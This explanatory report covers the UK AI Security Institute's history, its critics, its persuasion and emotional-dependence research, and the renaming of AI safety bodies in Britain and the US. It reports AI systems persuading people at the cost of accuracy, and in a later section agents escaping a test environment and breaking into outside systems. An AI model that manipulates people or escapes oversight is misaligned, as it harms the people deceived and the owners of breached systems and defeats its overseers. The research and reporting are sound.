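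The same founding paper set four priorities for AISI's early tests: help that models might give to criminals and other attackers, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. "Societal impacts" covered much of AI ethics, including psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. The government expected AI to make existing social harms worse, so it planned to study some of them after models were released, using incident reports and usage data. Its list did not include working conditions or environmental damage.

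### What critics found missing at Bletchley

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. Three British groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

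*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the signatories, who called the summit a "closed door event". They complained that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it focused on remote dangers from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to discuss people who lost their jobs because of an algorithm or were treated unfairly by a lender because of their postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses that were losing out to a few large firms.

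Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale". A state institute was well placed to investigate this, since the systems belonged to the state. But many of them were probably much simpler than the frontier models AISI was founded to test.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had defended the summit's agenda by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch after the summit, replied that plenty of well-funded organisations, many of them linked to technology companies, already concentrated on catastrophic risk. Marsh thought a government should instead be a counterweight to wealth and power. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU,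 while one of the main philanthropic funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because it counts only one fund and the companies also lobby about tax, competition and many other issues, but the gap is surely large.

Marsh did not object to the new institutes, but suggested that they check AI systems against the standards in the EU's AI Act, and study environmental impact, data collection and the treatment of workers as well as frontier risks. Marsh mentioned Kenyan workers who earned $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling toxic material for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre could worsen drought. The institutes could also hold citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would help decide how companies develop AI.

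Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, doubted that testing frontier models could make anyone safer. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argues that software becomes unsafe when it is too complex and flexible for anyone to specify what it should and should not do. The article compares AI companies with an American peanut producer whose chief executive kept having contaminated peanuts retested until the result was negative. Like Gebru and Torres, Dobbe makes a good case against certificates of safety. However, AISI had already said it would not issue them, and testing can reveal that a model is dangerous even if it cannot prove that a model is safe.

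### The persuasion experiments

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began hiring for social research early. In February 2024 it reported that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its Human Influence team studies open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. In one of the team's experiments, a player chats with a hidden "target" and tries to work out the target's gender, which the target may lie about. People and chatbots each play both roles, so the team can compare how well they deceive and spot deception.

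The team's best-known study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Five of the ten researchers worked at AISI. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a British political issue on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side of an issue, which they chose from a list of 707. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then calculated

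persuasive effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The best model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.76 points. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

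Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. If a developer multiplies the computing power that goes into a model's initial training by k, the trend across all the models predicts

gain in points ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀ k

A hundredfold increase would therefore add only about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

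Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, a second model predicted how far each would shift the person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open Meta model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared it would make AI propaganda irresistible.

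Models were most persuasive when they presented facts, or apparent facts. Those told to provide information and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for those told simply to be as persuasive as they could. When told to provide information, the best version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The researchers used a language model and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

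These findings concern power and public debate, which ethics researchers care about at least as much as safety researchers do. With extra training, a small open model can persuade nearly as well as a large one, so the richest companies don't have a large advantage, and political campaigns, fraudsters and foreign governments can have persuasive chatbots too. The findings also suggest that rules against using personal data in political messages would limit AI persuasion less than critics of such targeting might expect.

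The experiments measured opinions, not votes, and the participants were paid. A real campaign would first have to get voters to argue with a chatbot for several minutes. But models have improved since then, and according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they can now beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. However, AISI also found that in real-world settings chatbots may increase belief in misinformation no more than people's own internet searches do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

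### Emotional dependence and other risks to society

In 2025, the AI Security Institute added a Societal Resilience team alongside its Human Influence team. The new team uses data, interviews, case studies and field observation to track how people and organisations use advanced AI. *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four initial priorities: dependence on AI for critical decisions such as running an energy grid, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team also wanted to "monitor" AI's effects on the labour market, education, health care and justice, but did not make them priorities.

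The AI Security Institute's figures on emotional use of AI come from a survey of 2,028 people in the UK. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 per cent weekly and 4 per cent daily. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the first figure as "over a third of UK citizens". A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the true figure could be slightly above or below a third.

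The smaller numbers are more relevant to dependence, because the 33 per cent includes anyone who asked a chatbot for comfort just once after a bad day. The 4 per cent who turn to AI every day, about 80 people in the survey, are a more obvious concern. AISI also studied a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, a companion app, and found that negative posts rose sharply whenever the service went down. The rise alone proves little, because customers complain when any popular service stops working, but some users also described symptoms of withdrawal.

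AISI has also paid for outside research. In April 2025 it announced 20 "systemic safety" grants of up to £200,000 each, for projects to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. According to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final selection.

Several grants went to projects that an ethics funder might have supported. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads one on how workplaces can counter the risks of AI, and researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities are studying the use of AI in the public sector. Other projects examine AI in court decisions, the privacy risks of smart wearable devices, and models that can work out where someone took a photograph. The grants also fund training for union workers on the risks of AI. Some other projects are mostly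 technical, such as those on how AI agents compete and cooperate. No project title mentions discrimination or AI's use of energy and water, although a study of courts or hospitals might well uncover discrimination.

The 20 grants could cost at most £4 million. By February 2026, the Alignment Project, an AISI-led programme to make advanced models act as people intend, had raised £27 million and announced its first 60 grants. The £27 million is nearly seven times as much, but some of it comes from partner organisations, and AISI funds further work on resilience through a separate Challenge Fund. The difference doesn't show that AISI moved money from one programme to the other.

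### How much of AISI's work is social

AISI's publications give a rough idea of how it divides its effort. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists all 97 posts published on its blog by 26 October 2026. The table places each post under one subject, based on its title and summary.

| Main subject of post | 2024–2025 | 2026, to 26 October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social effects, including grants | 6 | 4 | 10 |
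| Cyberattack and defence | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment, control and unsanctioned behaviour | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Fraud and other crime | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Methods, software, partnerships and general news | 32 | 14 | 46 |

Ten of the 51 posts about a particular kind of risk are mainly about social effects. Cyber posts rose from one to nine between the two periods, while social posts stayed at about a tenth of the total. With so few posts, one or two more would noticeably change these shares. *RealityTest*, from June 2026, is about whether chatbots admit to being AI when people ask. None of the 18 posts after it was mainly about social effects, and several were about incidents in which AI agents acted in ways nobody had authorised.

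Counting posts gives a software announcement the same weight as an experiment with 77,000 people. It also undercounts secret work, because AISI publishes little about dangerous biology and says it cannot disclose the full scope of its methods. Staff numbers would be a better guide, but published totals, such as the "more than 30" technical researchers in May 2024, do not show how many worked on each subject.

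The titles and summaries show more about which social subjects AISI chose. Four of the ten social posts are about how chatbots talk to people, including whether they should seem human and whether they flatter their users. Two more are about persuasion and elections. One reports a pilot study of work that measured how much AI increased people's productivity, but not how it affected their pay, hours or supervision. None of the 97 posts is mainly about discrimination or environmental harm.

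### Two international reports

Governments at Bletchley also agreed to commission a regular review of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI helps provide its secretariat. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

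They explain that a narrower review could give more attention to uncertain risks and would complement other efforts, particularly a United Nations scientific panel on AI. This division of work is reasonable if the UN panel does its part and governments read both reports. People who study social harm were still involved. Alondra Nelson and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan were among the senior advisers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was a reviewer.

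The narrower scope still included some social subjects. Of the report's 51 pages on specific risks, seven cover influence and manipulation, seven cover human autonomy and five cover the labour market, together more than a third. Seven pages cover cyberattacks, and another seven cover biological and chemical risks. Like AISI, Bengio and colleagues kept the social risks that grow as models become more capable, and left out bias and environmental damage, which people were already studying in older systems.

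A second international document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), takes a similar approach. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to this list of priorities for safety research, including staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added "societal resilience" because growing numbers of incidents had shown that society had to prepare for failures and misuse as well as try to prevent harm.

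Their priorities include child safety, sexual images made without consent, and mental health. For mental health, they propose methods to stop models from reinforcing a user's harmful beliefs, and real-world trials in which a company would gradually release a product to more people, as in clinical trials of a drug. These proposals address harms people were already suffering, so the old complaint that safety researchers care only about the distant future doesn't apply to them.

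But the idea of resilience fits poorly with some of what ethics researchers study. It suggests a shock that society has to absorb, such as a wave of fraud or a power grid failure. A hiring system that steadily turns down qualified women may cause no such shock. The new chapter's three parts cover monitoring of AI use, responses to incidents, and infrastructure for AI agents. Each might help expose discrimination, but only if somebody decided to look for it.

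### Institutes in other countries

Other governments copied the British model with less money and put their institutes in different kinds of organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, while Singapore's belongs to a university.

| Country | Start | Host | Reported money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Technology department, later Cabinet Office | £100m initially, for the taskforce |
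| US | November 2023 | NIST | $10m in March 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre opened in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10m a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | C$50m over five years |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and companies | Up to 200m rupees initially |

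Some institutes give fairness a more prominent place than AISI does. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 that lists "fairness and inclusion" among ten things to check, along with privacy and toxic output. The government agency that works with Singapore's institute organised a test in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tried to draw out cultural stereotypes from language models, in their own languages and in English. A model that seems unbiased to testers in London may repeat insults about castes or ethnic groups that those testers would not recognise.

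India built this concern into its institute's remit. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who announced it, wanted research that used Indian data and reflected the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, he writes that safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and calls for fair access to data and computing power. The programme that funds the institute had already chosen research projects on reducing bias and auditing algorithms. Kore and Dhawan report that Brazil planned an institute for environmental applications of AI, though that is different work from measuring AI's effects on the environment.

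A wider remit does not guarantee much research. Canada's budget of C$50 million over five years is about £5 million a year, and Japan's 23 people are too few to investigate everything in a ten-point guide. When the institutes work together, they tend to choose subjects that all of them accept. Their joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

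### Why persuasion is easier to study than working conditions

AISI's methods are well suited to studying persuasion. It can randomly assign thousands of people to different chatbot conversations and measure the effects. These experiments need little help from AI companies, and the results may become more worrying as models improve, so an institute that studies frontier models has reason to repeat them.

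Much the same is true of discrimination by language models. A tester can give a model the same job application under different names and compare its decisions, and existing benchmarks do something similar for loans. AISI could run such a test before a model's release, so its neglect of the subject has more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty. AISI prioritises work on severe and widespread harm or threats to national security, especially where advanced capabilities make them worse. The American hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was harmful and widely used, but it was a simple prediction tool and would probably not have been a priority. Since February 2025, when the government renamed the institute, bias has also been outside its remit.

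One defence of this choice is that Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, whereas few public bodies anywhere can test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But those regulators may see only the finished product that an employer buys, while AISI can examine the underlying model, which thousands of employers might use. Kore and Dhawan also note that the institutes' leaders come mostly from computer science, and worry that this leaves out social scientists, ethicists and people who know particular regions well.

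Working conditions and environmental impact are harder to study because testing a chatbot doesn't reveal what the people who labelled its training data earned or how much water its data centre used. To do what Marsh proposed, an institute would need payroll records from contractors and meter readings from data centres. AISI can ask for these but has no power to make anyone provide them.

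## Why did governments drop the word "safety", and what did that change?

Between February 2025 and May 2026, governments dropped "safety" from the names of four public bodies that test AI or help others test it.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
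| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium |

The British and American governments mostly gave national security and economic growth as their reasons for dropping the word "safety". Britain dropped its promise to study bias but kept studying how people might lose control of AI. American officials cut both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills they wanted outside researchers to have.

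### The Paris summit

The summit after Bletchley and Seoul, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit". US Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Staff of the US AI Safety Institute were not invited, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI. Vance had just called for less regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about keeping the country safe, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports.

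Inclusion and sustainability are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety, so Britain was turning down a text on largely ethical themes, partly because it had too little about security. The declaration was non-binding, so the refusal had little practical effect, but it was an early sign of what both governments were about to do at home.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash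 growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's staff were scientists and "not politicians", so they did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. This is a weak reason not to study them. Parliament defined unlawful discrimination in the Equality Act 2010, and a scientist can measure whether a model rejects more women than men without deciding what the law should be. Research on weapons also requires value judgements, since somebody has to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much.

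Kyle's other main reason was economic. He argued that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so work on its risks would help the economy grow. He promised that AISI's tests would not be a barrier to selling AI in Britain. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

The new remit covered present harms as well as future ones, but the present harms Kyle mentioned were crimes. He cited criminals who had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials on a video call, and a fourfold rise in a year in reports of AI-generated child abuse material. AISI may investigate when a fraudster uses AI to impersonate a bank, but if the bank's own software treats some customers unfairly, that is left to other bodies. Much of AI ethics concerns harms like this unfair treatment, which respectable organisations cause in the course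 of ordinary business.

Loss of control, one of the central concerns of AI safety, is the large exception. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and AISI kept the subject after the government dropped the word "safety", even though loss of control doesn't require a criminal either.

### Whether bias had ever been a priority

Kyle said in February that AISI's work "won't change". Ten days after the Munich speech, he added in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". A spokesperson for his department went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

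This account is wrong about what the government had promised. Sunak had named bias when he announced the institute, and its founding paper included bias in its plans for early tests. The account is much closer to the truth about the research, because AISI had hardly begun to carry out the commitment when Kyle ended it. AISI had published no blog post mainly about discrimination before the renaming, and it has published none since.

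Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out bias. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, and could not tell whether the government still had a plan for them. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. This warning is a good reply to Kyle's economic argument, because if growth depends on trust, a government has reason to worry about unfair software as well as hackers.

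Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". His main concern was transparency. He argued that if the government stopped asking companies what data they used to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

The government replied that it was dealing with bias elsewhere. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that his department ran a Fairness Innovation Challenge to support ways of reducing discrimination. It also worked on AI assurance, methods of checking that a system does what it should. But a month earlier, the same department had split up its specialist unit for responsible technology, founded in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).

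The law lecturer Mando Rachovitsa writes in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that AISI's public material also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and stopped referring to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". Rachovitsa concludes that the British and American institutes now study only security risks. This overstates the change in Britain, because AISI still studies emotional dependence on chatbots and ways to stop models from acting against their developers' intentions. But the new wording is narrower, because "resilience", as in the Singapore Consensus, suits sudden shocks better than persistent unfairness.

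### AISI moves to the centre of government

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the technology department. AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body within the Cabinet Office. There it joined an AI Taskforce that aims to spread AI through public services and increase growth. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* compares the taskforce to the one that delivered Britain's Covid vaccines. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce.

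The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, and the minister for AI now attends Cabinet. It also put the people who look for dangers in AI in the same office as those trying to get more of the public sector to use it. That could be awkward if a test result threatens a popular project, but useful if the taskforce asks AISI to examine a system before a hospital or benefits office adopts it.

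Responsibility for the social effects of technology went to several other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, online safety and misinformation went to the culture department. The Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry just as AISI joined the Cabinet Office. The announcement did not name a new department for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or for AI assurance. In 2025 Kyle had told Parliament that his own department was handling bias, but by August 2026 that department no longer existed.

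### The American consortium's new instructions

The United States went further, starting with staff cuts. In February 2025 the Trump administration was dismissing recently hired employees across the government, a group that included most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff because the institute was little more than a year old. Fortune (2025) pointed out that deep cuts to the institute would not fit well with the stated views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, whose department oversaw it.

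The institute relied on a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that contributed research. Members signed a cooperative agreement with NIST, the institute's parent agency. The agreement of December 2023 had encouraged them to help find and fix discrimination by AI models on grounds of gender, race, age or wealth. In early March 2025 NIST sent members a new version, which WIRED obtained. The report, reposted as *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, describes three kinds of change:

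- NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.
- It dropped work on authenticating content, tracking where content came from and labelling synthetic media.
- It gave priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and asked one group for testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

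A researcher who had worked with the institute asked WIRED, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" Another researcher, from an organisation in the consortium, expected AI to become more unfair and less safe as a result. Both spoke anonymously, one for fear of reprisal.

The new agreement kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. It now refers to ideological bias, a political slant in what a chatbot says, rather than to models treating some groups of people worse than others. Political slant is also worth measuring, and research has found that it can disadvantage people on either side. But a model could be politically neutral and still reject more Black applicants for a loan. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) traces the new wording to a January 2025 executive order that called for AI free from "engineered social agendas".

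In July the administration applied the same idea more widely. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* reports that the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Michigan Public (2025) reports that President Trump also barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, in an order that treated DEI as an example of such bias. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

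British ministers had treated discrimination as another office's job, while the American administration objected to much of the work on it, for reasons unrelated to whether AI might one day escape human control.

### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It would run voluntary tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help American standards dominate internationally.

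"Demonstrable" is an odd description of this list. Rachovitsa objects that the word implies other risks are hypothetical, although researchers have documented plenty of psychological and social harm from systems already in use. In 2025, discrimination by software was easier to demonstrate than an AI-assisted biological attack, which was still a prediction. Weapons may deserve more attention because an attack could kill so many people, but that doesn't make the risk more demonstrable.

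People disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from reducing long-term risk and holding developers accountable to the public, and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

MacKenzie is right that the government kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, but CAISI's later priorities support Carvao. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: adoption of AI across the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The list doesn't mention fairness, any social harm, or loss of control, though "secure deployment" might include some research on the last.

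### The six task groups of May 2026

The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. NIST relaunched it on 29 May 2026 with six task groups. Four have little direct connection with social impact. They draft testing standards, study evaluation methods, write templates for documenting AI systems, and consider chemical and biological security. The templates could still help ethics researchers somewhat. A proper description of a face-recognition dataset, for example, might have revealed the shortage of darker-skinned women that Buolamwini and Gebru had to discover themselves.

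The other two groups come closer. One is developing tools for NIST's programme on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which could cover almost any effect on people. The other is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). Its name mentions bias, but NIST lists its subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST says the group aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and its partner is a research agency that serves the American intelligence services. Its work on misinformation may eventually help the public, but its purpose is to protect the analysts who read the models' output.

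Some of the subjects that NIST cut in 2025 may be returning. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists authenticating digital content among the consortium's areas of work, along with privacy, health care, law enforcement and monitoring AI after its release. The consortium's members could, for instance, choose to examine discrimination in a study of police software.

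Outsiders will have difficulty finding out what changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Under the new agreement, members may describe their participation only in a statement NIST wrote for them. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* also tells members to submit opinion articles for clearance before publishing them.

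NIST's stated purpose for the consortium has changed considerably since 2023. In November 2023, NIST wanted metrics to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" (NIST, 2023). By May 2026, the goal was "the development and use of AI" (NIST, 2026). A version of the invitation that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 refers to promoting "the development of super intelligence". Its list of 11 kinds of expertise that members can offer omits safety, fairness, responsible AI and sociotechnical methods, which were all on the 2023 list, and adds "security vulnerabilities".

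Bostrom's book warned about superintelligence. An agency that sets out to promote it, without asking for anyone with expertise in AI safety, is very unlikely to have let fear of catastrophe take over its agenda. The list does include governance and methods of making AI systems explainable, so members could still do some safety research under those headings.

### "Impact" in Delhi and "measurement" in San Diego

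The next summit, in India in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. "Impact" can mean economic benefit as well as social implications, so the title doesn't necessarily mean that social implications had replaced safety as the main subject. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes international meetings in this period as turning from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

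Some speakers did use the summit to argue for a broader idea of safety. In a session on 20 February, summarised in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum spoke first and argued that AI systems do harm because of the institutions, economies and politics around them, not only because of technical flaws. Lourino Chemane, who leads Mozambique's national AI strategy, said that safety meant "the protection of people, not only systems". Jibu Elias, an Indian researcher and activist, described tribal peoples whose languages the main AI systems leave out, and data centres that use groundwater in dry regions.

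They did not all agree on what should follow. Yannis Ioannidis, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, wanted to regulate the data that goes into the technology and how people use it, but not the technology itself. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI company, thought no system could be safe for everyone. She proposed that developers report which languages their systems cover and which risks they have not tested.

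Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who had advised the United Nations on AI, complained that almost all the leaders and chief executives who had spoken the day before were men. She expected the summit to end with "some sort of platitude statement". One critical session does not show that governments had adopted its speakers' priorities, and Hall plainly doubted that they had.

Hall also said that the international network of institutes used the word "measurement" instead of "safety" for political reasons. In November 2024, its founders had said they wanted to advance AI safety. Rachovitsa reports that Britain and the United States proposed a new name, which other members at first rejected, and that the United States stayed out of the second and third rounds of joint testing. The head of South Korea's institute responded to the pressure by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

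The members agreed in San Diego in December 2025 to drop "safety" from the network's name. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain would coordinate the network's work. The membership stayed the same, and Singapore and Canada still have bodies with "safety" in their names.

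The word "measurement" does not commit the network to studying any particular harm, and could apply equally well to discrimination or bioweapons. The network met in Seoul in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and keeping proper logs. A related paper by Singapore's institute recommends testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. This recommendation is a modest step towards what sociotechnical critics have asked for, and it came after the network had stopped calling its subject safety.

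### The incidents of 2026 and the bills in Congress

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into several outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted responsibility and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. The incident was both a cybersecurity breach and a limited loss of control. Politicians could now raise one of the oldest worries in AI safety without speculating about the future.

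On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to establish a framework for testing advanced models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers of frontier AI to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The bill has not become law. Obernolte and Trahan had been working on the subject before the break-in, so the incident cannot have started their work.

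In June they had published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a rulebook covering the workforce, education and research as well as cybersecurity and catastrophic risk. Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it. The July bill turned only the draft's section on frontier developers into formal legislation.

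Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft defined catastrophic risk in terms of death, serious injury and property damage. A biased hiring system causes none of these. Unlike similar state laws, the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so on a generous reading it might have covered deaths that accumulated slowly, such as those of patients overlooked by faulty hospital software. But its definition of a critical safety incident was narrower than the state laws' and left out a case that matters to safety researchers, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

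Some bills in Congress do address social harms. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* lists two from Representative Yvette Clarke, the AI Civil Rights Act and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring, housing, credit, health care and policing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop data centres from being built while Congress studies their energy and water use. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) includes a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud.

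Congress has made progress on some of these issues. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on harm to children online, including harm from chatbots. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) attributes the vote to outrage at Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to produce large numbers of such images.

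Congress, then, has addressed more than catastrophic risks. It has moved fastest on present harms where the victims and culprits are obvious and the parties can agree. Algorithmic discrimination is harder to see and is a partisan subject in American politics. Clarke introduced the first version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, four years before the open letters on extinction, and it did not pass then either.

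### Whether safety pushed ethics out

Safety and ethics both lost support in Washington in 2025, which suggests that enthusiasm for safety did not push ethics out of government. NIST removed both from the same list in the same month, Vance mocked concern about safety, and CAISI's later priorities were mostly commercial and strategic. Security and growth displaced parts of both agendas, and hostility to diversity programmes further damaged ethics.

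Albergotti had warned that if "AI safety" came to include bias, work on weapons risks might lose political support. The US government did drop the word "safety", but it kept testing for weapons risks under the name "security". It is hard to say how much the association with bias contributed to the change, because Vance's complaint in Paris was mainly about regulation.

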